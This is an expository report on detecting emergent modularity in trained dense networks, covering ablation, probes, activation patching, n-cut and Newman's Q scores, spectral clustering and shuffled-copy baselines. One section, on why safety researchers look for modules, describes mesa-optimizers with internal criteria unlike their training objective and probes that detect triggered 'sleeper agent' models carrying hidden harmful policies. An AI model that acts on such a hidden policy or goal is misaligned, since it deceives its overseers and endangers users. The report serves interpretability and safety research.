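# Measuring Emergent Modularity Inside Trained Dense Neural Networks

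## What it means for a trained network to have modules

An artificial neural network is a program whose behavior comes from a large collection of numbers adjusted by training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. In a dense network, the plainest kind, every unit in a layer can connect to every unit in the next, and the designer does not divide the network into separate parts. Training may still produce groups of units or connections that work partly on their own, which is called emergent modularity. Researchers have proposed many ways to detect it but have not agreed on what it is. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) calls defining and quantifying it an open problem, and *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) compares modularity to beauty in art, which everyone thinks is important but no one can define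 exactly.

### Units, weights, layers and activations

A unit, or neuron, holds a single number, its activation. Units sit in layers. The first layer receives the input, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit; the last gives the output, for instance a score for each digit from 0 to 9; the hidden layers lie between. A weight is the strength of the connection from one unit to another. The activation of unit *j* follows from the activations in the layer before it:

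$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

The unit multiplies each earlier activation $a_i$ by the weight $w_{ji}$ on its connection, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias $b_j$), and applies a fixed function $f$ to the total. A common choice of $f$, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps, over many examples, to reduce the error in the output. After training they stay fixed, while the activations still change with each input.

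The architecture of a dense network does not divide it into parts. Two hidden layers of 300 units, the size used in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026), have 90,000 weights between them, and the architecture does not distinguish one weight from another. A unit's position within its layer doesn't matter either, because swapping two units along with their weights leaves the outputs unchanged. Counting connections also fails to reveal modules. Béna and Goodman calculated that, for a network of two equal halves, a standard modularity score falls to zero once every unit in one half connects to every unit in the other. But training can change the size of the weights. If the weights between two groups of units shrink almost to nothing while those inside each group stay large, the network has acquired something like a boundary,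 even though every connection is still present.

Most large language models use the transformer design, which repeats a few kinds of building block. One kind, the attention head, carries information from one position in the text to another. Designers specify these blocks but not what any particular block will do. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) note more generally that recent networks are built from a few basic blocks, but it is not clear that they are modular in function.

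### Wiring and function

Modularity has two senses. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network divides into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which different parts of a network carry out separate, identifiable tasks. The two often don't occur together, though it is natural to expect them to.

A company on two floors joined by one narrow staircase can have structural modules but no functional ones. People talk mostly with colleagues on their own floor and seldom with anyone on the other, so a record of conversations would show two groups. But both floors handle invoices, complaints and repairs, so closing the upper floor would slow every kind of work and stop none. Suppose everyone then moves into one open-plan room, where only three people do the payroll, and those three sit far apart and talk to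 the whole company. The record of conversations would no longer show any groups, but the three would be a functional module, because in their absence nobody would get paid and all other work would continue as before.

*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) measures both properties in the same recurrent network (a network whose units feed back into one another over time), applying one modularity formula to the weights and to the correlations between the units' activities. Modularity in wiring and in function need not match. In their later paper, Béna and Goodman connected two groups of 25 units by an adjustable number of links and gave each group its own image of a digit. Even with wiring that counts as very modular, the groups specialized only weakly in their own digits. Because this is a toy network with a boundary that its designers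 imposed, the result doesn't show how often wiring and function differ in ordinary networks, but it does show that function can't be inferred directly from wiring.

When an algorithm sorts a network's units into groups, those groups are clusters. A cluster counts as a module only after someone has shown that it has a function of its own.

### Designed modules and emergent ones

Engineers can also build modules into a network. Shi and colleagues mention networks that combine predefined components according to the task, and sparse expert architectures, in which a routing mechanism sends each input to a few specialized subnetworks. Researchers know in advance that such networks have separate parts, though they may still discover what each part ends up doing. Emergent modularity is any division that appears without a designer specifying the boundaries. *Neural networks are more modular than single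 neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) treats the search for it as a separate line of research from the design of modular architectures.

A good deal of work falls between these two cases, with experimenters drawing no boundaries but changing the training process to encourage specialization. Shi and colleagues trained a dense network on five arithmetic rules at once, such as *a* + *b* and *ab*, and added a penalty on the size of the weights that drives many of them to zero. They then scored how far the importance of each selected weight was concentrated on a single rule. In the deepest block of hidden weights, the median score ended at 0.277 without the penalty and at 0.883 with a strong one, while the earliest block stayed comparatively unspecialized. Rossigneux (2026) uses competition during training for the same purpose in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence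 of Specialized Modules*. These results count as emergent because the experimenters never fixed where the divisions should fall, but much of the specialization comes from the penalty or the competition.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that ordinary training, which applies no pressure toward modularity, tends not to produce modular solutions in large networks, even when the task divides neatly into parts. In its experiments, networks with noise-free units learned non-modular solutions. A report of emergent modules is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what pressures the training applied.

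### Ablation, probes and activation patching

Three techniques recur in nearly all tests of function.

Ablation, or lesioning, means switching off chosen units or weights to see what the network can no longer do. If a network stops adding correctly but still multiplies after a researcher switches off one group of units, that group provides something the network needs for addition but not for multiplication.

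A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's activations. When a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the rest of the network may never use it.

Activation patching tests whether some of a network's activations cause a behavior by replacing them with activations from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a language model receives "The Colosseum is in" while the researcher overwrites some of its activations with those saved from "The Louvre is in". The researcher then checks whether the answer moves from Rome toward Paris.

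Each technique has its own way of misleading. A powerful enough probe can find patterns in noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control in which the same kind of probe has to learn random labels; only the margin over that control says much about the network. Ablation requires a decision about what to put in place of the missing activations. Zero is the obvious choice, but an activation of zero has no special meaning, and some researchers substitute the unit's average value or its value on a different input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists this choice among several that change the outcome and that papers often leave unstated. Patching detects only parts that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Exchanging the Colosseum for the Louvre will not reveal whatever registers that the sentence is in English,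 because that holds for both. (Usage varies, too: *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some authors count ablation as a form of patching. The narrower sense is the more useful one here, because the two techniques can disagree.)

### Why safety researchers look for modules

Safety researchers are particularly interested in whether a network has a module for search. A network trained on planning problems might learn more than a stock of good moves. It might learn to compare possible actions or plans by some internal criterion and output the one that scores best. A trained model that runs such a search is called a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion need not match the objective that its developers trained it on. If the search happened in a separate module, people could in principle examine that module to find out which plans it compares and by what standard, or restrict its inputs and outputs.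 If the search were spread through the whole network, there would be no simple way to do either. Behavioral tests cannot fully replace such an inspection because, as Barez and colleagues point out, they can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Some warning signs can be detected without isolating a module. The same survey describes simple linear probes that recognized when a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger sets off, had been triggered, with a score above 99 percent on a standard measure of detection (AUROC). However, such probes do not show how the model arrives at its behavior or provide a place to intervene.

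### Three questions to ask of any method

A claim to have found modules can therefore mean different things. Three questions help to tell these meanings apart: how much passes between the parts, whether a part does one thing, and whether only that part does it. This report uses them to compare methods that measure different quantities. Researchers have not adopted them as a standard, but similar criteria appear in earlier work. Béna and Goodman draw four properties of a module from the work of the philosopher Jerry Fodor: it carries out a sub-function of a larger function, it responds only to specific types of input, damage to it leaves other modules working, and it has restricted access to outside information.

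Graph methods use weights to estimate how much passes between the parts of a network. The normalized cut, for example, adds up the share of each cluster's connection weight that leaves the cluster. But weights are only a proxy for the signals that pass between clusters. A large weight carries nothing if it comes from a unit whose activation never rises above zero, while a thin connection may carry essential information. In Béna and Goodman's two-group network, each group needs to send the other only a single bit, whether its digit is odd or even, and the correct answer to the overall task depends on that bit. Correlated activity is also a poor proxy, because two groups that receive the same photograph will be correlated even if no connection joins them.

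**Does a part do one thing?** Saha and colleagues use the double dissociation, the standard test in neuroscience, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. A one-sided result is much weaker evidence, since a lesion may hurt addition more than multiplication only because addition is more fragile. Béna and Goodman warn that even double dissociations can mislead when they rest on single lesions. The answer also depends on how finely functions are divided. A group of units that serves all arithmetic has one function if arithmetic counts as a single function, but at least four if addition, subtraction, multiplication and division are counted separately. An experiment can separate only the functions that its tasks distinguish.

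It is also unclear what counts as a part. Single neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated, a property that Barez and colleagues define as polysemanticity. Saha and colleagues argue that this is a fact about individual neurons and doesn't show that the computation as a whole lacks parts with a single function, because two functions may involve all the same neurons and still occupy separate combinations of their activity. Finding that individual neurons lack a single function therefore leaves open whether other kinds of unit have one.

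Lange and colleagues quote the engineer Hod Lipson's test for how localized a function is within a system. The test measures how much the system's function depends on the elements inside any chosen chunk, then how much that dependence itself depends on elements outside the chunk. The more the dependence relies on outside elements, the less localized the function is.

Redundancy makes this the hardest of the three to establish. Heimersheim and Nanda give the case of two components, either of which is enough to produce a behavior. Ablating one changes nothing, because the other still produces the behavior, so the ablated component looks dispensable. But if we run the network on an input that does not produce the behavior and patch in the same component's activations from an input that does, the behavior appears, so the component looks decisive. Both observations are correct. *A Theory of Conditional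 Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same difference formally. In its model, the quantities that determine whether patching a component suffices and whether ablating it does damage are in general unrelated, and neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

In language models, one component can partly take over the function of another. In sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", certain attention heads copy the missing name to the output. When researchers ablate one of them, a backup head that normally contributes little partly replaces it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this backup behavior made up about 70 percent of the lost effect. Circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behavior, are also imperfect. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small,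 necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behavior. So a sensible answer to whether a network has modules will usually be a proportion rather than a yes or no.

Safety researchers have two uses for modules in mind, inspecting them and isolating them, and each requires a different definition of a module. To inspect a search module, researchers need a part of the network that does little besides search, because otherwise its activations mix plans with other information. The network also must not compare plans outside that part. Isolating a module requires more. The information crossing its boundary has to be limited enough to control, and no other part of the network can be able to take over its function once engineers cut it off. Attention heads can fail this last condition even on a task as simple as copying a name.

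## Turning a network's weights into a graph and dividing it

If two parts of a network exchange little information, the connections between them should be weak, and researchers can look for weak connections without running the network. They treat the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and divide it where the edges are weakest. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers with a standard algorithm called normalized spectral clustering. This paper superseded *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which used nearly the same method on smaller networks. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) then extended the work in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*.

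### From weights to edges

Filan and colleagues turn a dense network into a graph by making every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the output scores. Undirected edges join neurons in adjacent layers. Each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network weight between the two neurons, so network weights of −0.8 and 0.8 both become edge weights of 0.8. Pruning, which deletes small weights during training, leaves some neurons with no connections, and these are excluded from the graph.

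Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly the filter responds at each place. The graph's nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers, and the graph omits the input layer and the dense layers at the end. The connection between two channels is a small grid of numbers, for instance three by three, and the edge weight is the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm). Filan and colleagues got similar results with the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares.

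Many of these networks use batch normalization, which divides each channel's values by their standard deviation σ and multiplies them by a learned factor γ, so the raw weights misstate how strongly one channel affects the next. If σ is 0.1 and γ is 1, every incoming weight has ten times its apparent effect. Filan and colleagues therefore multiply the weights by γ and divide them by σ. Hod and colleagues multiply them by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$, where ε is a small constant.

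This gives a single table, the adjacency matrix *A*. Its entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between neurons *i* and *j*, or zero if there is no edge.

### Scoring a division

The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, $d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$. The volume of a cluster, vol(*X*), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. An edge inside the cluster counts twice in the volume, once for each end, while an edge that leaves counts once. If $W(X,\bar X)$ is the total weight of the edges between cluster *X* and the rest of the network, the normalized cut of a division into *k* clusters is

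$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

The volume in the denominator prevents trivial divisions. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that minimizing only the weight of the cut edges often just separates one node from the rest. Under the n-cut, a lone neuron contributes 1, the worst score a cluster can have, because all its edge weight leads outside the cluster.

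Filan and colleagues also interpret the n-cut as a probability. Suppose we pick one of the *k* clusters at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The chance that this edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by *k*. This makes n-cut/*k* roughly the share of edge weight that leaves a cluster. It isn't the exact share because the average counts every cluster equally, however small its volume.

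Hod and colleagues put a factor of 1/2 in front of the sum, so their formula gives half the value for the same division. They take the factor from von Luxburg, who adds it to avoid counting each cut edge twice. It doesn't change which division is best, but n-cuts from the two papers can't be compared directly.

As an example, take a network of two chains, each with one input neuron, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. The two connections inside each chain have weight 0.9. Each input also connects to the other chain's hidden neuron, and each hidden neuron to the other chain's output, with weight 0.1. That makes four cross-links. If each chain is a cluster, the weight between the clusters is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. In each chain the input and output neurons have degree 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and the hidden neuron has degree 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.0, so each volume is 4.0. Then

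$$\text{n-cut}=\frac{0.4}{4.0}+\frac{0.4}{4.0}=0.2$$

Dividing the n-cut by *k* = 2 gives 0.1, so 10 percent of the edge weight crosses the boundary. For comparison, if edges ended in each cluster in proportion to its volume, regardless of where they started, the n-cut would be *k* − 1, which is 1 for two clusters.

### Finding the division

There are only 31 ways to split six neurons into two groups, so a computer can try them all. A network with a thousand neurons has far too many splits to try. Minimizing the n-cut is also NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best split, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead.

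It starts from the graph Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *A*, where *D* is a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that every neuron receives a number $f_i$. Then

$$f^{\top}Lf=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2$$

and this total is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. Minimizing the n-cut exactly would require every neuron in a cluster to have the same number, chosen from a short list of permitted values. Spectral clustering drops that requirement and allows any numbers at all, which turns the search into routine linear algebra. The solutions are eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian, $L_{\text{norm}}=D^{-1}L$. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue.

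The algorithm computes the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every neuron one coordinate, so each neuron becomes a point in *k*-dimensional space. K-means then sorts these points into *k* clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest cluster center, recalculates the centers, and repeats both steps until the centers stop moving.

Why this works is easiest to see when a graph consists of *k* separate pieces. Exactly *k* eigenvalues are zero, and all the neurons in a piece land on the same point. Weak links between the pieces scatter the points slightly. In the two-chain network, the smallest eigenvalues are 0 and 0.2. The first eigenvector gives all six neurons the value 1, while the second gives 1 to one chain and −1 to the other, so k-means recovers the chains. Because the example is symmetrical, the second eigenvalue equals the n-cut.

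The algorithm can divide larger graphs poorly, and von Luxburg stresses that there is no guarantee on how close its answer comes to the best one. Her example is a family of ladder-shaped graphs with some rungs missing. The best balanced division cuts two edges, but a closely related version of the algorithm always cuts along the ladder, severing a number of edges that grows with the ladder's length. The n-cut that Filan and colleagues report for a network is therefore the score of the division their algorithm found, and a better division may exist. Clusters were less stable for large classifiers trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, so Filan and colleagues ran k-means on these from 100 random starting points instead of the usual 10.

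### Rescaling one neuron

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* notes that multiplying every weight in a network by the same number doesn't change the n-cut, because the cut and the volumes grow by the same factor. Rescaling a single neuron does change it, which is a serious flaw because the network can still compute the same function. If we multiply a hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, its activation is also multiplied by 10. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then leaves the next layer's input unchanged.

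Apply this to the hidden neuron of the first chain. Its incoming weights become 9 and 1, and its outgoing weights become 0.09 and 0.01. The weight between the chains is now 1 + 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.21, the first chain has volume 19.39 and the second has 4.81:

$$\text{n-cut}=\frac{1.21}{19.39}+\frac{1.21}{4.81}\approx 0.31$$

Edges between the chains still carry exactly 10 percent of the total edge weight. The score rises because the first chain now has four fifths of the volume, so the severed weight equals a quarter of the second chain's volume. The chains are also no longer the best division, since moving the first chain's output neuron into the other cluster gives an n-cut of 0.30, the lowest of all 31 splits. The rescaling has changed which neurons appear to belong together without changing what the network does.

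Filan and colleagues recognized the problem when they tried to make networks more clusterable by penalizing the smallest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian during training. These eigenvalues are lower when a graph is easier to divide. Training could reduce the penalty just by rescaling neurons, without making the network any more modular. So after each training step they rescaled every hidden neuron to give the vector of its incoming weights and bias a length of √2, and changed its outgoing weights to compensate. With zero biases, this procedure turns both versions of the two-chain network into the same network, with an n-cut of 0.2.

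That is only a partial reply. Filan and colleagues normalized the weights this way only when they used the penalty, so their other n-cuts depend on the scales that training happened to produce. Those scales need not be arbitrary. For example, a penalty on squared weights discourages large imbalances between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. But the n-cut still depends on both what the network computes and how its weights happen to be scaled. The length √2 is also a convention, which they chose to keep the benefits of a common way of setting initial weights. A different length would generally change how much the output layer counts relative to the others, and therefore change the n-cut.

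### What the graph leaves out

Taking the absolute value of each weight erases the difference between a connection that excites a neuron and one that inhibits it. *Introduction*, the opening post of a 2022 research project on modularity, points out that two connections can cancel each other out every time, in which case the graph shows communication where there is none. The graph also omits biases, so a neuron keeps all its edges even if a large negative bias means it is always off.

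Researchers also have to choose *k*, the number of clusters. Filan and colleagues used 12. The 2020 paper used 4, partly to save computing time, and Hod and colleagues used 16 for small networks and 32 for ImageNet ones. The raw score depends heavily on *k* and means little without it. In pruned dense networks that Filan and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, the share of edge weight leaving a cluster was about 17 percent with 2 clusters, 50 percent with 4 and 74 percent with 12.

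The paper's comparisons with shuffled copies of the same networks gave similar results for 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, but with 2 clusters none of 40 networks stood out from its copies. The paper doesn't explain this difference, but a rough calculation suggests that with only two clusters the algorithm may simply have separated early layers from late ones, which is possible in any layered network, shuffled or not. The networks had 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 10 outputs. If every connection had the same weight, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, close to the measured values of 0.31 to 0.33.

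Newer work chooses *k* based on the network. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* sorts the eigenvalues and sets *k* to the number that come before the largest gap. For four clean clusters, the fourth eigenvalue is near 0 and the fifth near 1. In the two-chain network, the eigenvalues begin 0, 0.2, 1, and the jump after the second correctly indicates two clusters. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) tries every *k* from 2 to 10, with five random restarts each, and keeps the division with the best score. Both methods improve on a fixed *k*, but they still return a *k* when the network has no clear clusters, since some gap is always the largest and some *k* always scores best.

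Neurons that are almost disconnected can make the n-cut misleadingly low. Suppose two neurons share an edge of weight 0.01, and their edges to the rest of the network total only 0.0001. As a cluster, they send out about half of one percent of their edge weight, which is an excellent score even though they do almost nothing. If eleven of twelve clusters are like this and the twelfth contains the rest of the network, the n-cut is close to zero even though most of the network is undivided. Filan and colleagues sometimes found near-zero n-cuts in dense networks trained with a penalty on squared weights, and attributed them to very unbalanced divisions like this one. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero, which was sensible but required them to judge which low scores to believe.

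Transformers pose a more basic difficulty, because part of the network has no natural neurons to use as nodes. Each block of a transformer reads from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each position in the text, and adds its output to it. In a dense network, the ReLU acts on every neuron separately, which fixes what the neurons are, apart from their scale and order. Nothing comparable acts on the separate numbers in the residual stream, so one could rotate its coordinates and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behavior, provided that the normalization steps between blocks are adapted too.

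The graph, however, would change. If a stream has just two numbers, each with its own writer and its own reader, the graph consists of two separate paths, and dividing them gives an n-cut of 0. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each writer and each reader connects equally to both numbers, and the same division has an n-cut of 1, the value for a graph with no cluster structure. Filan and colleagues studied only image classifiers, where the problem is milder. Some of those networks have skip connections, through which a layer also feeds layers further on. Hod and colleagues handle these by treating a unit that feeds several layers as several separate neurons.

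### Newman's Q

The main alternative to the n-cut is Newman's *Q*, after the physicist Mark Newman. It is the usual measure in biology, and the word "modularity" in network science often refers to it specifically. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), which applies it to neurons in transformers, writes it as

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here 2*m* is the sum of all the degrees, and δ is 1 when neurons *i* and *j* are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the expected edge weight between the two neurons if edges formed at random while every neuron kept its degree. *Q* is therefore the share of edge weight inside clusters minus the share expected there by chance. For the two-chain network, *Q* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

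Unlike the n-cut, *Q* lets researchers compare divisions with different numbers of clusters and keep the best, because coarse divisions don't automatically score better. A single cluster containing the whole network, for example, always has a *Q* of 0. The modularity project searches for the division with the highest *Q*, then normalizes that value using the average *Q* of networks with randomly assigned edges.

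But *Q* is also sensitive to rescaling. The same change to one hidden neuron that raised the n-cut from 0.20 to 0.31 lowers *Q* from 0.40 to 0.22, and moving the first chain's output neuron into the wrong cluster again improves the score. The chance term also suits layered networks badly, because it assigns some expected edge weight between neurons in the same layer, even though the architecture allows no edges there.

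Signs are easier to restore. *No Clustering, No Routing* and *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* calculate *Q* separately for positive and negative weights, then subtract the negative-weight score from the positive-weight one. The 2026 paper also keeps the direction of each connection. Inhibition within a cluster lowers this signed *Q*, which may or may not be desirable, depending on the question. For example, two groups of neurons that compare options by suppressing each other are doing one job together. A signed *Q* would tend to separate them, while an n-cut on absolute weights would tend to keep them in one cluster.

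### The dispute over definitions

Some researchers think a graph is the wrong thing to measure, so improving these scores won't solve the problem. *Selection Theorems* collects posts by a team that formed at the AI Safety Camp in 2022, mentored by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, to study what modularity is and what makes learned systems acquire it. In *Introduction*, the team uses *Q* "for lack of a better one" but objects that "Neural networks are not weighted graphs." Researchers must choose how to turn a network into a graph before applying *Q*, and the team found none of the usual procedures uniquely justified. Rescaling a neuron supports this objection, because the network still computes the same function but the standard procedure turns it into a different graph with a different best division.

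The team wanted to measure how much information parts of a network exchange. As they point out in their post, mutual information, the amount that one part's activations reveal about another's, fails for the same reason as correlated activity, because parts that never communicate can still score high if both preserve most of the same input.

To separate communication from shared input, researchers would have to intervene, for example by patching one part's activations and recording how the other part responds. If the other part receives nothing from the patched part, it would not respond, no matter how much input they share. But the result would depend on which values the researchers patched in and how often they used each one. Those choices would be arbitrary, like the choice of graph they replace, and the method would take far more compute than a calculation on the weights.

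The n-cut can still be useful even if it isn't the right definition of modularity. Computing it requires no data and only standard linear algebra, and a crude proxy may be enough to suggest where to look. The signed scores and automatic choices of *k* from 2025 and 2026 make it less crude, but the objection still applies because they also measure graphs. For now, researchers can judge such a score only by what it predicts, such as which abilities a network loses when they ablate a cluster.

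## Comparing trained networks with shuffled copies

A low n-cut alone is weak evidence that training made a network modular. If the network's weights are uneven, the clustering algorithm can cut through whichever weights happen to be small. Pruning makes low cuts easier to find, because a graph with few edges is easier to divide than a full one, even when the edges are placed at random. The architecture can also lower the n-cut. When Filan and colleagues clustered Inception-V3, an image classifier built from parallel branches, on average only 24.2 percent of a cluster's edge weight left the cluster. In their dense networks the figure was rarely below 70 percent, so Inception looks far more modular. But the figure was still 24.5 percent after they shuffled the weights within Inception's graph, so nearly all of the apparent modularity came from the network's design rather than its training.

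They therefore report each network's absolute clusterability, which is how low its n-cut is, and its relative clusterability, which is how low its n-cut is compared with those of shuffled copies of the network.

### How the baseline works

To shuffle a dense network, Filan and colleagues randomly reorder the entries of each layer's weight matrix, including the zeros. Each layer of the copy has the same weights as the original, but they are assigned to random connections between neurons. They then turn the copy into a graph, cluster it and record its n-cut. They do this 50 times for each network, or 100 times for the large ImageNet classifiers. For convolutional networks, they shuffle the edge weights of the finished graph, which amounts to changing which two channels each small grid of filter weights connects.

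The z-score measures how far the trained network lies from its copies, in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{\text{n-cut}_{\text{trained}}-\text{mean}_{\text{shuffled}}}{\text{standard deviation}_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

A negative z-score means that the trained network is easier to divide than its average copy. The p-value estimates how often shuffling alone would give a score as low as the trained network's. If *r* of the *n* copies have an n-cut that low or lower, the standard estimate is

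$$p=\frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

The added ones count the trained network among the possible arrangements, so *p* never reaches zero. The smallest possible value is 1/51, just under 0.02, with 50 copies and about 0.01 with 100. A network reaches this minimum only if it is more clusterable than every copy. The test is one-sided and detects only networks that are more clusterable than their copies, so a network that is much less clusterable gets a *p* close to 1.

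The test can fail to rule out chance when a network is very small, even if the network divides cleanly. The two-chain network from the previous section is an example. Each of its two layers has two weights of 0.9 and two of 0.1, and its n-cut is 0.2, which is very low. Shuffling can arrange each layer in six ways, which makes 36 possible copies. In six of them, the strong weights again form two separate groups, so the n-cut is also 0.2. About one copy in six therefore matches the original, and *p* will be around 0.17 however many copies we make.

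Pruned networks need a second baseline, because a pruned network might be easier to divide than its shuffled copies only because pruning removed the right connections. To check, Filan and colleagues also made stricter copies by shuffling only the non-zero weights among their existing positions, which keeps the pattern of connections but changes which ones are strong or weak. In the pruned networks they tested this way, trained on two sets of small images, the stricter copies were easier to divide than ordinary copies, and the trained networks were easier to divide than either. Both the choice of connections and the placement of large weights on them therefore contribute. With dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, the pattern of connections contributed much more.

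### Dense networks on small images

For the main experiments, Filan and colleagues trained dense networks with four hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothing. After 20 passes through the data they trained for 20 more while pruning away 90 percent of the weights. They compared plain training with dropout, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) and with a penalty on their squares (L2), and trained five networks for each combination. These are the average n-cuts on MNIST with 12 clusters:

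| Training | Trained | Shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.024 | 10.165 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.639 | 9.387 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain, pruned | 8.880 | 9.183 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.350 | 9.247 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, pruned | 10.063 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty, pruned | 8.335 | 8.599 | 3 of 5 |

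Without a weight penalty, every network scored better than all of its shuffled copies, and the same was true on Fashion-MNIST. Dividing the scores by 12 gives the approximate share of a cluster's edge weight that leads out of the cluster. This share is about 84 percent in a plainly trained network and 85 percent in the shuffled copies. With dropout and pruning, it is 70 percent in the trained network and 77 percent in the copies. The second gap is large enough to be interesting, but most of a cluster's weight still connects it to the rest of the network.

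The table also shows that a drop in the absolute n-cut can overstate the gain in modularity. Before training, these networks have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, and plain training followed by pruning lowers the score to 8.880. The shuffled copies of the pruned networks average 9.183, so most of the drop comes from having fewer connections and a different mix of weights.

It is unclear why dropout helps. It could have had the opposite effect, since randomly removing units during training may favor networks that keep redundant versions of the same computation in different places.

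### A significant difference can be tiny

Filan and colleagues also tested six ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained, from the VGG, ResNet and Inception families. Five had lower n-cuts than all 100 of their shuffled copies, and Inception-V3 had a lower n-cut than 99. This is the broadest positive result in the paper, and it involves networks that people used. The last two columns below are calculated from the published n-cuts.

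| Network | Trained | Shuffled (mean ± standard deviation) | Standard deviations below the mean | Reduction in n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 22 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 8 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 2 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 57 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 60 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 5 | 1.1% |

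ResNet-50's n-cut is about 60 standard deviations below that of its shuffled copies, so its weights are clearly arranged differently from chance. The figure of 60 is imprecise because the standard deviation is rounded to 0.001. But the difference is only 1.4 percent of the n-cut. About 34.4 percent of a cluster's weight leads out of it, compared with 34.9 percent after shuffling, which is too small a difference to be much help to an engineer trying to isolate a cluster.

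ResNet-18 has the largest reduction in the table but the smallest z-score, because the z-score depends on how much the copies vary as well as on how far the trained network lies from them. In a big network, random differences tend to average out across the many weights, so the copies can have almost identical scores, and even a small difference from them is highly significant. ResNet-50 and the plainly trained MNIST networks both had n-cuts 1.4 percent below their copies, but for the MNIST networks this was only about four standard deviations. ResNet-18's copies vary much more than the others, perhaps because the clustering algorithm, which is less stable on these large networks, divided different copies in different ways.

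Inception gives another reason to be careful with z-scores. If its copies' scores followed a bell curve, a score nearly five standard deviations below the mean would almost never occur by chance, but one copy in 100 scored at least that low. The p-value doesn't assume any particular curve, so it is safer for judging whether a difference exists. The n-cuts themselves are more useful than either for judging how much the difference matters.

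### Where the test fails

Small convolutional networks mostly fail the test. Filan and colleagues trained networks with three convolutional layers of 64 channels on the same two image datasets. After pruning, none of the 40 networks was easier to divide than all of its copies, and most were harder to divide than the average copy. Plainly trained MNIST networks, for example, averaged 10.462 after pruning, against 10.034 for their copies. Before pruning, 13 of the 40 passed, including all ten trained with an L2 penalty. Those ten passed by a wide margin (8.050 against 10.252 on MNIST), but pruning reversed the result, to 10.754 against 9.764. Pruning therefore made these networks less clusterable relative to their copies, whereas it makes dense networks more so.

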